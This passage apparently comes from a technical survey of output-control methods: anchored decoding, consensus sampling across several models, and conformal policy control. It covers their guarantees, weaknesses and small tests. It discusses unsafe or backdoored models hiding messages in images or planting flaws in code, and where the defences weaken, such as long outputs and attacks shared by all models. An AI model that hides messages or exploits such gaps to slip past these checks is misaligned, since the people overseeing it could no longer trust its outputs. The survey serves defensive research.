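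*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text and a stronger model that may have memorized protected works. It sets a single limit on how far the whole text, up to a maximum length, can diverge from the safe model, so a longer text can diverge less per token on average.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, for example when a user sends many prompts. The definition also permits copying if the prompt contains the protected text, since a safe model would repeat it too.

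### Agreement among several models

For most harms, nobody can build a safe model by removing a few documents from the data. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume instead that a developer has k models and that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
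2. Calculate the output's probability under all k models.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. After R rejections, abstain and return nothing.

With three models and s = 2, an output to which the models give probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 has a 75% chance of acceptance. If one model always writes an output and the other two give it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its chance of acceptance is 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Rejecting such outputs is useful against harms that no inspection can detect, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a deliberately planted flaw in a long program. The model that planted the message or flaw gives the output a far higher probability than the others do.

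For any set of unsafe outputs, the method's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of returning a given output equals the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the total chance is at most R times that average. The number of tries therefore caps the likelihood ratio, as in best-of-n.

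Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The test was easy, because the bad source always produced the same picture for a given key and the two good sources were the same model. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

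Long outputs are the main difficulty. The program abstains if none of its R rounds ends in acceptance, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially with length.

For example, suppose that in a series of yes-or-no choices, one safe model has a 50% chance of choosing yes each time and another has a 60% chance. Their distributions overlap by about 31% over 100 choices, but by only 0.14% over 1,000. If a third model's outputs never overlap with those of either safe model, the program needs about 5 rounds to answer at least half the time with 100 choices, and about 1,000 rounds with 1,000 choices. The allowed risk rises from 5 times to 1,000 times that of the safe models. The method is much better suited to short, constrained answers,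 such as a yes or no, a chemical formula or a name.

The safe models must also be safe on the same prompt. The method would block a backdoor planted in one model, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some attacks work on nearly all current models. Repeated use also adds risk. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to track acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

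Consensus sampling ignores how useful an output is, so it could supply a quantilizer's base distribution. Suppose a program draws 100 outputs this way with R = 5, counts an abstention as a harmless output, and picks at random from the best 10. The cap of 5 from consensus sampling and the cap of 10 from quantilization then multiply to 50.

### Setting the cap from data

None of these methods tells a developer what cap to choose. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate one from records of a safe policy. They start from a safe policy P and a new policy N that someone has trained for reward, and combine them as follows:

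Q(y) = min(N(y), b · P(y)) / ψ

The constant b controls how far Q can move toward the new policy, and ψ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With one safe model, this is the smoother sampler of Vyas and colleagues.

The likelihood ratio is capped at b/ψ, which can be much higher than b. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 90% of the time. With b = 10, the numerator is 0.1 for both the risky action and the safe action, so Q takes each half the time. This makes the risky action 50 times as likely as it was under the safe policy.

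A program can sample from Q without calculating ψ. If it draws from the safe policy and rejects some outputs, it needs b/ψ draws on average, which is 50 here. If it draws from the new policy instead, it needs 1/ψ, which is 5. Training can therefore avoid much of the computation that best-of-n uses to find rare outputs, while the program still enforces a cap on the ratio.

To choose b, the developer sets a tolerable average loss and records the losses from the safe policy's outputs. The program starts with a small b and estimates the loss under Q by weighting each recorded loss by its likelihood ratio. It adds an allowance for the next output, assuming that output will have the maximum loss. It then raises b as long as the estimate stays within the tolerance. The theorem guarantees that the average loss stays within the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much replacing one record would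 change b. In practice the exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

This method needs a safe policy that already meets the tolerance and a harm that people can measure. Taylor's bound doesn't require a measurable harm. The method also needs a lot of data when harms are rare. With 1,000 records, no losses and a cap of 10, the next output has about 1% of the total weight, so the method can't certify a risk below about 1%. To certify a risk of one in a million at the same cap, it would need about 10 million records. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so some prompts may carry a much higher risk.

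Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a simulated molecule design problem, using a small language model and sequences of 32 tokens. The share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80% without a cap. Adding a cap limited this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer tries.

Much longer sequences would be harder to handle. Each additional token makes the new policy's typical outputs less likely under the safe policy, so at a fixed b, ψ falls and the true cap rises. The program would then have to use a smaller b, which keeps Q close to the safe policy.
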